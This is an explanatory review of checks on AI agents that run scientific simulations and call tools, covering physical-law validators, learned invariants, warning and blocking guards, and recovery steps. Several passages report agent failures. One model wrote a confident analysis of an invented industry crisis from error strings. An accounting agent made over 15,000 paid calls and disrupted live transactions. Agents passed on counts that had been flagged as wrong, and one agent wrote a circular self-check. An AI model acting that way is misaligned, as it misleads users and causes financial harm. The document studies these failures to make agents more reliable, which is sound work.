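AutoMOOSE attempted 25 tasks on copper. It wrote a valid input file for all 25, but only 19 simulations finished, and the Skeptic accepted 15. Four of the ten failures came from placeholder material constants that the input generator had used instead of copper's. Two were three-dimensional runs with overly large time steps. The other four finished normally but didn't fit the growth law closely enough.

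The Skeptic accepted the same 15 runs that met the benchmark's success criteria. The paper presents this as independent support for its results, but the agreement adds little because the two sets of tests are nearly the same. Both require a completed run, a falling grain count and a good fit to the growth law.

### A growth law that correct runs can miss

The growth law says that if N is the number of grains, 1/N should rise in a straight line over time:

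1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where N₀ is the starting number and k is the growth rate. The Skeptic requires k to be positive and R², a measure of how well the simulation fits the law, to be at least 0.90.

This law describes the average behaviour of many grains. With only 15 grains, the count falls in a few large steps and fits a smooth curve poorly. Manna and colleagues also ran simulations from human-written input files. The fits to those runs had an R² of 0.750 at 450 kelvin and 0.804 at 600, so both would fail the Skeptic's limit. At 300 kelvin, no grains disappeared in either the human-written run or AutoMOOSE's, because copper's grain boundaries barely move at that temperature over so short a time. Those correct runs would also fail the requirement that k be positive.

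A poor fit therefore makes a run implausible, not impossible. The Allen–Cahn equation offers a stricter test. Multiplying the rate of change of η by δF/δη and adding up over the whole volume gives

dF/dt = −L ∫ (δF/δη)² dV

The square can't be negative, so the free energy can't rise in a closed box at constant temperature, however few grains it contains. The Skeptic tests energy only for the alloy, but the same test would work for copper.

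Some wrong runs also fit the growth law. Three of the four runs with placeholder constants had an R² of 0.92, because R² measures how well a straight line fits the data, whatever the line's slope. These runs were caught because they didn't finish. If the solver had completed them, they would probably have passed every test the Skeptic applies to a single copper run. To catch the wrong constants, the Skeptic would have to compare k with a value expected for copper. The carbon dioxide simulations had a similar problem, since their mass balanced at any injection rate.

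Such a comparison needs a wide tolerance when the samples are small. The input files set copper's activation energy, which controls how quickly growth speeds up with temperature, at 0.230 electronvolts. A set of 15-grain runs at several temperatures gave 0.296, and the human-written set gave 0.267. The researchers recovered 0.228 only after 1,000 runs with up to 500 grains and a correction for sample size.

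Five of the 25 published prompts ask for between 40 and 200 grains, but no run in the published results started with more than 30. If the runs used those prompts, the Skeptic should have caught the mismatch. The paper may print a different version of the prompts, since the prompts and results also disagree about the category of some tasks. Or an agent may have left out the requested number when it turned the prompt into a plan, and the Skeptic compared the run with the plan.

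### The Judge Agent checks the method before the run

A simulation with the right equations can still give nonsense if the numerical method is unstable. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes a system that looks for this before any code runs. A language model turns the user's request into a specification, which lists the equations, boundary conditions, starting conditions and required accuracy. The Judge Agent then checks five things:

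- The dimensions agree.
- The boundary and starting conditions are complete and compatible.
- The problem has a single, stable solution, and the chosen method converges to it.
- The specification describes the right type of problem.
- The computer can reach the required accuracy at a reasonable cost.

The third check matters most for chemical reactions. If a substance decays as dy/dt = −ky, the simplest method multiplies y by (1 − kΔt) at each time step. With k = 1,000 per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the multiplier is 1 − 10 = −9. After three steps, a concentration of 1 becomes −729, when the true value is almost zero. Shorter steps would fix this, but in one of Yang's problems, burning methane, the fastest processes are about 10 billion times faster than the slowest. A simulation with steps short enough for the fastest processes would take far too long, so the Judge rejects this kind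 of method and the system picks one that stays stable with longer steps.

After the run, the Judge checks conservation, physical bounds and symmetry, among other properties. One of Yang's examples reconstructs an image from simulated CT scans. Without the Judge, the program used a scanner rotation of 360° instead of 180°, and the image had doubled edges and 5,326 negative values. A material can't absorb a negative amount of X-rays, so checking for values below zero is enough to reject that image.

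If a check fails before the run, the system redesigns the simulation up to three times or rejects the problem and explains why. If a check fails after the run, the system refines the simulation again or an expert reviews it.

### What the Judge caught

Twelve scientists from 12 institutions each submitted six problems from their own research that they had already solved. A coordinator from outside Yang's company collected all 72 before the system ran any of them, and Yang fixed the success criteria in advance. This is a much better design than testing on problems the developer used while building the checks.

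The system solved 64 of the 72 problems (89%) with the Judge and 38 (53%) without it. The Judge helped most on the 24 research-level problems, where success rose from 29% to 79%. Of the eight problems the system didn't solve with the Judge, it correctly rejected three as having no well-defined answer, rejected two because the wording was ambiguous, ran out of memory on two, and answered one incorrectly.

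Yang also removed the checks one at a time.

| Check removed | Problems solved, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Stable solution and method | 50 |
| Boundary and starting conditions | 56 |
| Dimensions | 60 |
| Type of problem | 62 |
| Cost | 64 |
| All checks after the run | 64 |
| Every check | 38 |

The dimension check added four solved problems and the stability check added 14. Removing the post-run checks didn't change the number solved, but it let through six more results with physical flaws.

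Yang measured silent failures on the 72 problems, 12 others used during development, and 50 inputs designed to cause trouble. A silent failure here is an answer that differs from the expert's by more than the allowed error, with no warning to the user.

| Checks in use | Silent failures in 134 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 56 (42%) |
| Before the run | 8 (6%) |
| Before and after the run | 2 (1.5%) |

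The drop is large, but the 1.5% is a poor guide to ordinary use because more than a third of the cases were either development problems or deliberately difficult. The figure is also uncertain, because the paper's list of difficult inputs marks three failures that the final checks missed, which would make the rate 2.2%.

One of the misses involved buckling. If you press on the ends of a thin ruler, it bends to one side, but a perfectly straight ruler also satisfies the equations of balance. A simulation can settle on the straight shape, which will pass a symmetry check. Yang suggests changing the inputs by 5% and rerunning the simulation to see whether the answer changes sharply, but hasn't built this check yet.

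The reported false-alarm rate is 1 in 72, or 1.4%, which is lower than a user would experience. The checks after the run flagged six answers that Yang counts as correct. Consultation resolved five of these flags, so the 1.4% includes only the sixth. An agent with nobody to consult would have had six of its 64 correct answers flagged, or about 9%.

Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the system and discloses this as a significant conflict of interest. Three outside researchers successfully repeated the 12 development problems, but not the 72 new ones. The paper also names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model in one place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another, so anyone repeating the work would first have to find out which produced the results.

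### GRACE and the limits of a particle detector

GRACE, an agent that Hill and Ryoo (2026) built to design particle detectors, takes its bounds from textbook physics. Some of these detectors contain liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle passes through it. Sensors around the argon count the photons, and the count indicates the particle's energy.

Liquid argon produces about 40,000 photons for each megaelectronvolt (MeV) of energy, so a 5 MeV particle produces about 200,000. A simulation that detects 250,000 must be wrong, because the sensors can't detect more photons than the argon produced. GRACE also checks that light rises in proportion to energy, and it flags any result that differs from the expected amount of light by more than a factor of two.

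Chance also limits how precise the detector can be. If it counts N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so the relative uncertainty can't be much below 1/√N. In a simulation of DarkSide-50, a dark matter detector, the sensors counted 1,479 photons at 1 MeV. The limit is therefore 2.6%, and the simulated uncertainty of 2.58% matches it within the margin of error. An uncertainty of 0.5% would have clearly indicated a mistake.

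If a check fails, a language model chooses one of seven responses: retry, skip the step, make a new plan, use another tool, run a more detailed simulation, redo an earlier step or escalate the problem. Skipping is the riskiest because the agent can carry on without resolving the failure. AutoMOOSE's recovery program doesn't have the option to skip.

One of Hill and Ryoo's four case studies, on DarkSide-50, has a result that looks suspicious. GRACE increased the number of sensors from 75 to 100, and the light detected at 5 MeV tripled, from about 1,474 to 4,491 photons per MeV. A third more sensors should detect roughly a third more light, or about 1,970 photons per MeV. The reported value is 2.3 times that, which exceeds GRACE's own limit for an anomaly. It is still physically possible, since the sensors would detect only about 22,000 of 200,000 photons. Hill and Ryoo advise caution about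 the size of the improvement, but the run finished without a change of plan.

The starting design was wrong too. Hill and Ryoo told the agent to take the detector's design from a published paper, but it used 75 sensors, and they report that the real DarkSide-50 has 38. GRACE also used 75 for ProtoDUNE, a very different detector for neutrino research, which suggests that the number was a default. A detector with 75 sensors is physically possible, so none of the textbook bounds would reject it, but comparing the simulation with the source paper would catch the error.

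Hill and Ryoo kept the agent from using the detectors' measured performance so that it couldn't copy the answers. That makes sense during the design work, but a comparison afterwards would have been useful. ProtoDUNE's measured light yield was 1.9 photons per MeV, while GRACE's simulation gave 653. Hill and Ryoo describe such results as upper limits because the simulation leaves out many sources of loss, but a limit more than 300 times the measured value doesn't help much with a design.

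### Who writes the test?

The Skeptic and the Judge mostly apply tests that their developers wrote in advance. In GRACE, a language model also writes the success criteria for each step of its own plan. If the model misinterprets the request, its simulation and its test can contain the same mistake.

One of Yang's deliberately vague requests was to solve a diffusion problem with "k = 0.1", without saying what k was. Suppose the user means a material's thermal conductivity, 0.1 watts per metre per kelvin. If heating a cubic metre of the material by one degree takes a million joules, its diffusivity D is 0.1 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁷ square metres per second. Heat typically spreads a distance of √(2Dt) in time t, or about 2.7 cm in an hour.

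Now suppose the model uses k as the diffusivity. Its simulation spreads the heat about 27 metres in an hour. If the model also writes the test, the test will use D = 0.1 in the same formula, get 27 metres and pass. A conservation check also passes, because the total heat is the same however far it spreads. A dimension check would catch the mistake only if the user had given the unit of k.

Someone who works with insulation would reject 27 metres immediately. *Chain of Unit-Physics* (Sharma and Raman, 2025) has experts turn that kind of knowledge into small physical tests before a model writes any code. A test for a burning gas, for example, could require the fractions of all the substances to add up to 1. The agents then revise their program until it passes. On a combustion problem, their program matched an expert's to within about 0.003% on average, while commercial models and coding agents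 without the tests failed to produce a correct solver. But this was a single problem in the researchers' own field, so it doesn't show how well the method works elsewhere or how long experts would need to write tests for a new subject.

Tests based on general laws are supported by broader evidence, mainly from Yang's 72 problems. They also take less work, since a developer can write a mass balance once and use it for every closed system. But they can't show whether the agent simulated the right thing, as with the 75 sensors. The Judge partly makes up for this by checking the specification. The language model wrote the wrong equations for four of 20 vague or incomplete requests, and the Judge caught all four because the dimensions didn't agree or the values weren't physical. A wrong specification with consistent dimensions and reasonable values would be much harder to catch.

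The evidence for tests that a model writes itself is the weakest, because none of these papers compares them with tests from another source. GRACE's work on ProtoDUNE includes a circular test. The agent predicted that 100 sensors would detect 870.1 photons per MeV, which is the original 652.6 multiplied by 100/75. Hill and Ryoo hadn't fully simulated the larger design, and the calculation assumed that the light detected would increase in proportion to the number of sensors. The agent then took that proportional increase as evidence that the number of sensors limited the light detected.

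A second model could write the tests from the user's request without seeing the first model's plan or code. That would keep some of the first model's mistakes out of the tests, though two models can misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Developers could measure how many errors the tests still miss by planting some that don't stop the simulation, such as a wrong material constant, and counting how many the tests catch.

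## Invariants learned from past tool results: the Outcome Monitors experiments

People or language models wrote all the tests described so far, but a program can also derive tests from a tool's past results. If a tool has always returned a positive price, a price of −$50 is suspicious, even if nobody wrote a rule about prices. Panthi and Abdelfattah built Outcome Monitors, a system that does this, and reported in August 2026 how well it helps agents recover from silent faults.

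### Rules that have held so far

The approach goes back to Daikon, which Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) describe in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. Daikon records the values of a program's variables while the program runs, then looks for rules that all the values satisfy. It tries 75 kinds of rule, such as x ≠ 0, a ≤ x ≤ b, x ≤ y and y = ax + b. A rule that fits all the recorded values is only a likely invariant, because a later run could break it.

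One of the paper's examples is a stack, a list in which programs add and remove items at the same end. Daikon reported that no item in the stack was ever null (a placeholder for "nothing"). The stack's code doesn't require this, but the test run had never added a null item. Daikon filters out some of these accidental rules by estimating how likely a rule is to hold in random data. It can also avoid comparing unrelated quantities, which would produce useless rules such as "a temperature is always smaller than the number of seconds since 1970."

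Accidental rules are still common. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, sampled 50 of Daikon's rules from six Java projects. Reviewers who didn't know which tool had produced each rule judged that 38 (76%) held only because the tests hadn't tried an input that would break them. In a second tool, a language model proposed rules after reading the source code, and test runs eliminated the false ones. Only 9 of 50 rules from that tool (18%) were accidental. An agent's developer often can't use this method, because the source code of an outside tool may not be available.

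An earlier system, AGORA+, applied Daikon to web services. It converted recorded requests and responses into a format Daikon could read, according to *MASTOR* (2026), a paper on a competing method. Another competitor, *SATORI* (2025), points out that the learned rules may be wrong or incomplete if the recorded responses lack variety or contain faults. A single faulty record, such as a price of −$1, is enough to eliminate the rule that prices are positive.

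### From four readings to a rule

Panthi and Abdelfattah started from 400 ToolMaze runs without faults. They divided the tasks into five groups and tested each group with rules learned from the other four, so no rule came from the task it was checking. For each tool, their program notes which fields always appear and what type of data they hold. It then looks for five kinds of rule:

| Rule | Evidence needed to accept it |
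|---|---|
| A number is always positive | At least 3 samples, all above zero |
| A text value comes from a fixed set | A field name that suggests a category, at least 4 samples and at most 8 different values |
| One date never comes after another | At least 2 samples of one of three preset pairs of dates |
| Two numbers are linearly related | At least 4 samples, with at least 3 different values, that fit y = ax + b |
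| The result repeats part of the request, such as a flight number | At least 2 samples |

One exception is enough to drop a rule. The program accepted 15,041 of 15,551 candidates in under two seconds, without calling a language model.

Suppose the level tool from the tank example returns both the depth of the water and its volume, which it calculates from the depth. Its last four results were:

| Depth (m) | Volume (m³) |
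|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 |

All four results fit volume = 0.8 × depth, so the program accepts this as a linear rule. The program needs at least three different values because a straight line fits any two points. If the tool now returns a depth of 1.25 m and a volume of 1.8 m³, the rule predicts 1.0 m³ and the check fails. A range check would miss this error, and a balance check would need the pump's records to catch it.

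The program also infers from the same four results that the volume is always positive. The first time the tank is empty, the correct reading of 0 will cause a false alarm. The program cannot distinguish this rule, which reflects only how full the tank happened to be, from the linear rule, which reflects the tank's shape.

It also wouldn't learn the linear rule from two separate sensors, because the numbers must fit the line to within 10⁻⁸ during learning, and ordinary measurement noise is far larger than that. The method suits numbers that software calculates from one another.

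One of the linear rules in the ToolMaze experiments related a shopping cart's subtotal to its number of items. Such a rule may hold in a small simulated shop, but it would soon fail in a real one because items have different prices. A result that breaks such a rule is implausible but not necessarily impossible.

### What the agent receives

If a result satisfies every rule, the agent receives it unchanged. Otherwise the software adds an advisory signal, a warning that leaves the agent free to choose its next action. For the faulty tank reading, it would look roughly like this:

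```json
{
  "tool_result": { "depth_m": 1.25, "volume_m3": 1.8 },
  "outcome_contract": {
    "status": "inconsistent",
    "violation": {
      "tool": "read_tank",
      "property": "affine_relation_broken",
      "path": "volume_m3",
      "expected": 1.0,
      "observed": 1.8
    },
    "admissible_recovery_tools": ["read_tank", "read_backup_gauge"]
  }
}
```

The last line lists tools that might provide the same information. It always includes the original tool, in case a second call works. In ToolMaze, the others come from the benchmark's public files, which list the tools that can replace one another. The software doesn't use the task's solution or the fault's location. In the main experiment, 91.5% of the signals listed at least two tools, so the list rarely revealed the answer.

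### Recovery on ToolMaze

The main experiment used 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, each with one silent fault. Every model attempted each task once with the signals and once without.

| Model | Completed without signals | Completed with signals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
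| All four | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |

A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 to 20 in a separate test. Across the first four, the signals turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. The prompt already warned every agent that tools might return unexpected data, so the signals helped beyond that general warning. Even with longer reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens, the two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 tasks without signals and 55 with them.

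Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared the signals with a second language model that reviewed each tool call before it ran. On another 80 tasks with the DeepSeek models, agents completed 29 of 160 runs without help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the signals. The signals raised the total cost from $1.85 to $1.98, while the reviewer raised it to $11.09. The comparison favored the signals because the reviewer checked each call before the tool had returned anything wrong.

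A separate team, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), found a similar benefit in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They ran Outcome Monitors on 180 ToolMaze tasks with seven other models. Agents using the monitors completed 30.5% of the tasks that had silent faults, compared with 23.2% for agents that had only a checklist for inspecting results.

Most runs in the main experiment still failed, even with the signals. After a signal, agents switched to a listed substitute in 48.6% of cases, called some other tool in 33.5%, retried the same tool in 14.0% and made no more tool calls in 3.9%.

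### An impossible status and an unbalanced payment

In a second experiment, agents served customers of a simulated online shop from the benchmark τ-bench. The rules came from the shop's order database instead of past tool results. The researchers planted two faults in each of 50 tasks, one at a time. The first gave an order a status that doesn't exist in the shop. The second made the payment differ from the total price of the items, which violates a conservation rule for money.

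| Fault | Completed without signals | Completed with signals |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Broken payment balance | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

These figures are for DeepSeek V4 Flash. V4 Pro gained 18 percentage points on the status fault and 6 on the payment fault, and the 6-point gain could easily be due to chance. With 50 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 23 points or more, so the signals may have helped a little with payments.

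The difference probably comes from how much each fault mattered to the task. An agent needs an order's status to decide what it may do with the order, and the false status caused 88% of runs without signals to fail. The wrong payment caused at most 30% to fail, which left fewer failures for the signals to prevent. On the payment fault, the signals turned nine failures into successes and nine successes into failures.

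A test with simulated phone apps showed the same thing. The checker flagged a fault in all 32 tasks, but agents completed 25 of them with or without the signals. In such cases a perfect detector can't raise the completion rate much, though it could still stop an agent from telling a customer the wrong amount.

### A warning with nowhere to go

To find out which part of the signal helped, Panthi and Abdelfattah took out the list of alternative tools. They tried three versions on 57 new ToolMaze tasks with the two DeepSeek models:

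| What the agent received | Completed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 of 114 |
| Warning without the list of tools | 30 of 114 |
| Warning with the list of tools | 43 of 114 |

The warning had no effect without the list. The agents could already see every tool on the list, but none of the tool descriptions named a substitute, so an agent that distrusted a weather report had to work out which other tool might provide one.

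This experiment is weaker evidence about detection than it first appears. The only information in either warning was that the result might be unreliable, and the software attached the warnings to every result, right or wrong. The agent couldn't use them to find the fault, so it isn't surprising that they didn't help. The experiment shows that the list is useful, but an accurate warning about one specific result might still help without it.

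Another comparison used the same list but changed the message. Agents completed 40 of 114 runs when the message named the broken rule and 43 when it gave only a general caution. Naming the rule may matter less than one would expect, but the study was too small to rule out a difference of up to about 18 percentage points.

Dip and colleagues tested the missing case, in which a warning appears only when a check has failed. Their agents had to count records in a catalogue, such as tumour samples that had passed quality control. The catalogue's search service returned a wrong count every time, for example because it ignored one of the search conditions.

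The check in the Outcome Monitors experiments works like a mass balance. Suppose a catalogue has 100 tumour samples, of which 70 passed quality control and 30 didn't. The counts for the two groups must add up to 100. If the service doesn't apply the quality condition, it returns 100 for each group, and the total is 200. The software around the agent sends the extra queries itself.

Agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs without any check, 70.1% with a plain warning, and 37.2% when the warning also named tools for recovery. Correct counts also fell, from 14.1% of runs with the plain warning to 9.8% with the warning that named tools. Agents instead answered far more often that they couldn't determine the count.

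Explicitly allowing the answer "cannot be determined" in the prompt worked even better. With this permission, the warning left only 18.2% of answers wrong. Without a failed check, the same permission made almost no difference. Detection therefore seems most useful when the agent also has a clear next step, such as calling another tool or reporting that it has no answer.

### What learned rules miss

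Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their detector on individual results from difficult ToolMaze tasks. It caught 79.6% of the silent faults and raised a false alarm on 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only the format caught 55% and raised false alarms on 18%.

ToolMaze's faults may suit these rules unusually well, so the researchers also tried eight kinds of fault based on real incidents in a working agent system, written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. Detection fell to 46%. The detector caught 25 of 30 faults (83%) in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 (22%) hidden in plausible text. It missed all eight truncated results, the kind the earlier agent had received when it summed half a table and reported 32,000 as the total revenue.

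The signals didn't improve completion on these faults, because agents finished about two thirds of the tasks without the signals. But the corrupted value reached a later tool call or the final answer in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it. The benchmark counted most of those runs as successes.

The catalogue counts are even harder for learned rules. When Dip and colleagues tried Outcome Monitors on them, agents gave wrong counts in 72.2% of faulty runs, barely better than with no check. The learned rules fired in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of clean ones. A count of 100 instead of 70 is still a positive number in the right field, so the error shows up only in a relation between several queries.

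### How many alarms are real?

A false-alarm rate of 1.39% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare the faults are. Let p be the share of results that are faulty, d the share of faults that the detector catches, and f the share of correct results that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If 1% of 10,000 tool results are faulty, the detector catches about 80 of the 100 faults. It also flags 1.39% of the 9,900 correct results, which is about 138. Only 80 of the 218 alarms, or 37%, are real.

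| Faulty results | Faults caught, out of 10,000 results | False alarms | Alarms that are real | The same, if detection is 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 139 | 5% | 3% |
| 1% | 80 | 138 | 37% | 25% |
| 10% | 796 | 125 | 86% | 79% |

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more faults. If 1% of results are faulty, catching every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real from 37% to 42%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 54%.

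False alarms also add up over a long task. If each correct result has a 1.39% chance of a false alarm, a run with ten results has a 13% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9861¹⁰). The observed rate was close to this, with 14 of 114 runs without planted faults (12%) receiving a false signal.

Agents completed 74 of those 114 tasks both with and without the monitor, but five runs succeeded only with it and five only without it. These tasks had no planted fault to recover from, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of these changes. An agent can still do worse if it abandons a correct result.

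On the best estimates, the monitor is worth using even if most runs have no fault, because it gained 17.2 points on faulty runs and lost nothing on clean ones. At the pessimistic ends of the uncertainty ranges, it gains 11.25 points on faulty runs and loses 5.26 on clean ones. If q is the share of runs with a fault, the gain and loss balance when 11.25q = 5.26(1 − q), which gives q = 0.32, so the monitor would help overall only if more than about a third of runs had faults like ToolMaze's.

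The detector also ran on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 real web tools and flagged 0.80% of them. Some flags were real failures, such as an airport service returning an error message inside a response marked as successful. Most flags, however, were for missing or unexpected fields. Only 8 of 590 came from the rules about positive numbers and linear relations, so this test is weak evidence of how well learned rules would catch physically impossible values.

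### Warn the agent or block the result?

The alternative to an advisory signal is a blocking guard, which stops a suspect result from reaching the agent. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe one, *ToolGate*, which keeps a record of facts the agent may rely on and gives every tool two conditions. The first must hold before the agent can call the tool, and the second before the result can enter the record. For the tank, the second condition could be that the volume lies between 0 and 2.0 m³. If the tool returned 2.6 m³, ToolGate would discard the reading and leave the record unchanged.

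Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on tasks with realistic sets of tools. GPT-5.2 completed 57.0% of the tasks when ToolGate enforced both conditions and 46.2% when it didn't check results. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all calls, including 11.8% because of what the tool returned. More than half of those results were empty. These figures don't show how many of the rejected results were wrong, and the experiment didn't include planted silent faults, so the improvement can't be compared directly with that of Outcome Monitors.

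Dip and colleagues did compare warning and blocking directly, on the catalogue counts. With a plain warning from the check, 70.1% of answers were wrong. When their software instead withheld any count that failed the same check and accepted only checked counts as answers, 1.7% were wrong. With three newer models from OpenAI, blocking reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

This is the best argument for blocking, because many agents see a warning, sometimes mention it, and report the number anyway. But correct answers also fell, from 16.4% with no check to 2.4% with the guard. In nearly all the other guarded runs, the agent said it couldn't determine the count. Blocking is worth that loss if a wrong count would ruin an experiment, but not if a rough figure would do.

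The argument for warning instead of blocking is that a check can be wrong. If 1% of results are faulty, a guard that blocked results using the learned rules from the audit would discard about 138 correct results for every 80 faulty ones. A warning would leave all 138 available. The filter that rejected Hakuto-R's correct altitude readings was in effect a blocking guard.

Dip and colleagues choose between blocking a result and warning about it by how certain the check is. If a learned rule has held for n correct results, they estimate its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). Their software blocks a result only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. The tank's linear rule has four examples, so its estimated rate is 1/6, or about 17%, and the software would only warn. None of the learned rules in their ToolMaze tests had enough examples to block. When they tried blocking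 on those rules, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% with warnings, a difference too small to show which works better.

They treat the catalogue check as exact and always block when it fails. That seems right for a law or a definition, but even this check assumes that every sample has a quality result. If 5 of the 100 tumour samples have no result, 70 passed and 25 failed, the two groups add up to 95, and the guard would withhold the correct count of 70. Developers should look for such exceptions before they let a check block anything.

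A guard can also return information that helps the agent continue. Dip and colleagues found that 10 of 15 public research databases ignore a search filter with the wrong name and return the count of all records. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. When agents worked from documentation with one wrong filter name, they gave the right count 3.5% of the time. With a guard that rejected unknown filter names and returned a list of the valid ones, this rose to 70.8%.

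Success seems to have depended on the list. With the full set of checks, agents found the right count in 100% of runs on ChEMBL, where the list included the correct filter name. They succeeded in only 29% of runs on a gene database where the filter had to go inside the search text, which the list didn't show them how to write.

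## What an agent should do after a check fails

Once a check fails, the agent has to decide what to do with the value and what to do next. Two systems in everyday use got this decision wrong in 2026. One treated an error message as data and wrote an article about it, while the other kept trying to fix a bad record until it had run up a bill of about $50,000.

### An error message that became an analysis

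Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. It uses language models to carry out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. The silence lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

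| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | An older command shell switched off a monitoring program's own alarm |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A model left out one line, and every later field moved up a place |
| A program swallowed or shortened the error | 5 | An alert said "Bad Gateway" when a provider's free quota had run out |
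| A model turned the error into a plausible story | 4 | An invented industry crisis |
| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool didn't work | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The invented crisis began with one malformed character in a job that looks for themes in about 290 notes. The character cut a request short, and the server returned an HTTP 400 error because it couldn't read the request. A logging function then wrote the error to the channel that carried the data, so the cache filled with error strings. The next model, which was supposed to find themes in that cache, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models). The user received it as a routine digest. The most important fix was a single operator that sent log messages to a different channel.

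A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. That share partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents, because a failure that the tests caught would not have been included. Wu and the AI model Claude also classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. The result is still a poor sign for physical readings, because a tank level that is 20% too high is much harder to spot than a fake industry crisis.

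### 15,000 calls about one empty value

The accounting agent's case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. The details come from Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a blog post based on press coverage of that report. A financial company used the agent to sort out discrepancies in its ledger and let it read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), and the tool it called to format the record failed.

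The agent kept trying to correct the record, with no attacker involved. It made over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at roughly $3.30 each, and disrupted live transactions.

Better detection wouldn't have helped here, because the agent had already encountered the failure. Churchill argues for a spending limit that the software checks before each paid call, since a billing alert arrives after the money is spent. At $3.30 a call, a $100 limit would have stopped the agent after 30 calls.

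### Six steps

A safer response to a failed check has six steps:

1. Keep the suspect value out of later steps.
2. Record which invariant failed and by how much.
3. Test for a unit mistake or a wrong input.
4. Retry a limited number of times, if repeating the call is safe.
5. Consult an independent source.
6. If the conflict remains, stop or ask a person.

The harmless steps that use the fewest resources come first. Withholding a value and writing a record take almost no resources, and a test for a unit mistake uses numbers that the agent already has. A retry requires another call, checking a second source may take more resources, and asking a person usually takes the most. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others.

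### Withhold the value but keep the evidence

Withholding an output that fails a check makes sense if the agent does better with no evidence than with bad evidence. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, keeping the prompt, actions and number of steps the same and changing only the data from the tools.

| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
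|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same kind of questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School maths with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The top two rows show how closely the answer's wording matches the correct answer, scored out of 100. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

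The calculator test is the closest to a faulty sensor or simulator. The calculator changed whole-number results by about 10% and gave the same wrong number whenever the agent repeated a calculation. The model solved 52% of the problems with no calculator results and 14% with wrong ones.

These conditions were severe because the models kept getting wrong evidence. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on the fact-combining questions, not far below its 44.8 with good evidence. So one bad value needn't ruin a task if a good one replaces it. The models are also old and mostly small, and newer models' scores may drop less.

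The software around the model should withhold a value that fails a check, because an agent can express doubt about the value and use it anyway. In runs by Qwen2.5-7B, more hedging in the first step was associated with more failures.

The agent needs to see that the call failed. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tried different ways of presenting a tool error to 13 open models. Removing the failed call and its result from the conversation made Llama models much worse at stopping when they should. Keeping the failed call and adding a note in a new user turn avoided this. The note gave the error and a sentence of advice, for example that retrying wouldn't help.

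On ToolMaze tasks with explicit errors, this method raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The method finds errors by their flags and wording, so it can't detect a silent fault alone. A failed invariant check could supply the error message it needs. For a tank reading, the conversation would then show that the balance check failed, while the number itself would stay in a log where the next tool call can't pick it up.

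### Record what failed

The "Bad Gateway" alert shows why the details matter. The original response named the exhausted quota, but three programs shortened the message in turn, and Wu received two days of alerts with no usable information.

A record of a failed check should include the rule, the expected and reported values, the residual, the tolerance and the arguments of the call. The size of the residual helps diagnose the failure. A residual just above the tolerance may be ordinary noise, while a reported value 1,000 times too large suggests that the tool returned litres instead of cubic metres.

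The record also has to distinguish a check that passed from one that couldn't run. In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive kept failing because macOS was blocking access to the drive. macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty output as normal.

### Test for a unit or input mistake

The agent should look for the cause of a failed check before retrying, because repeating a bad request usually produces the same bad answer. To find a unit mistake, it can compare the ratio of reported to expected values with known conversion factors. To find an input mistake, it can compare the arguments the tool received with what the user asked for.

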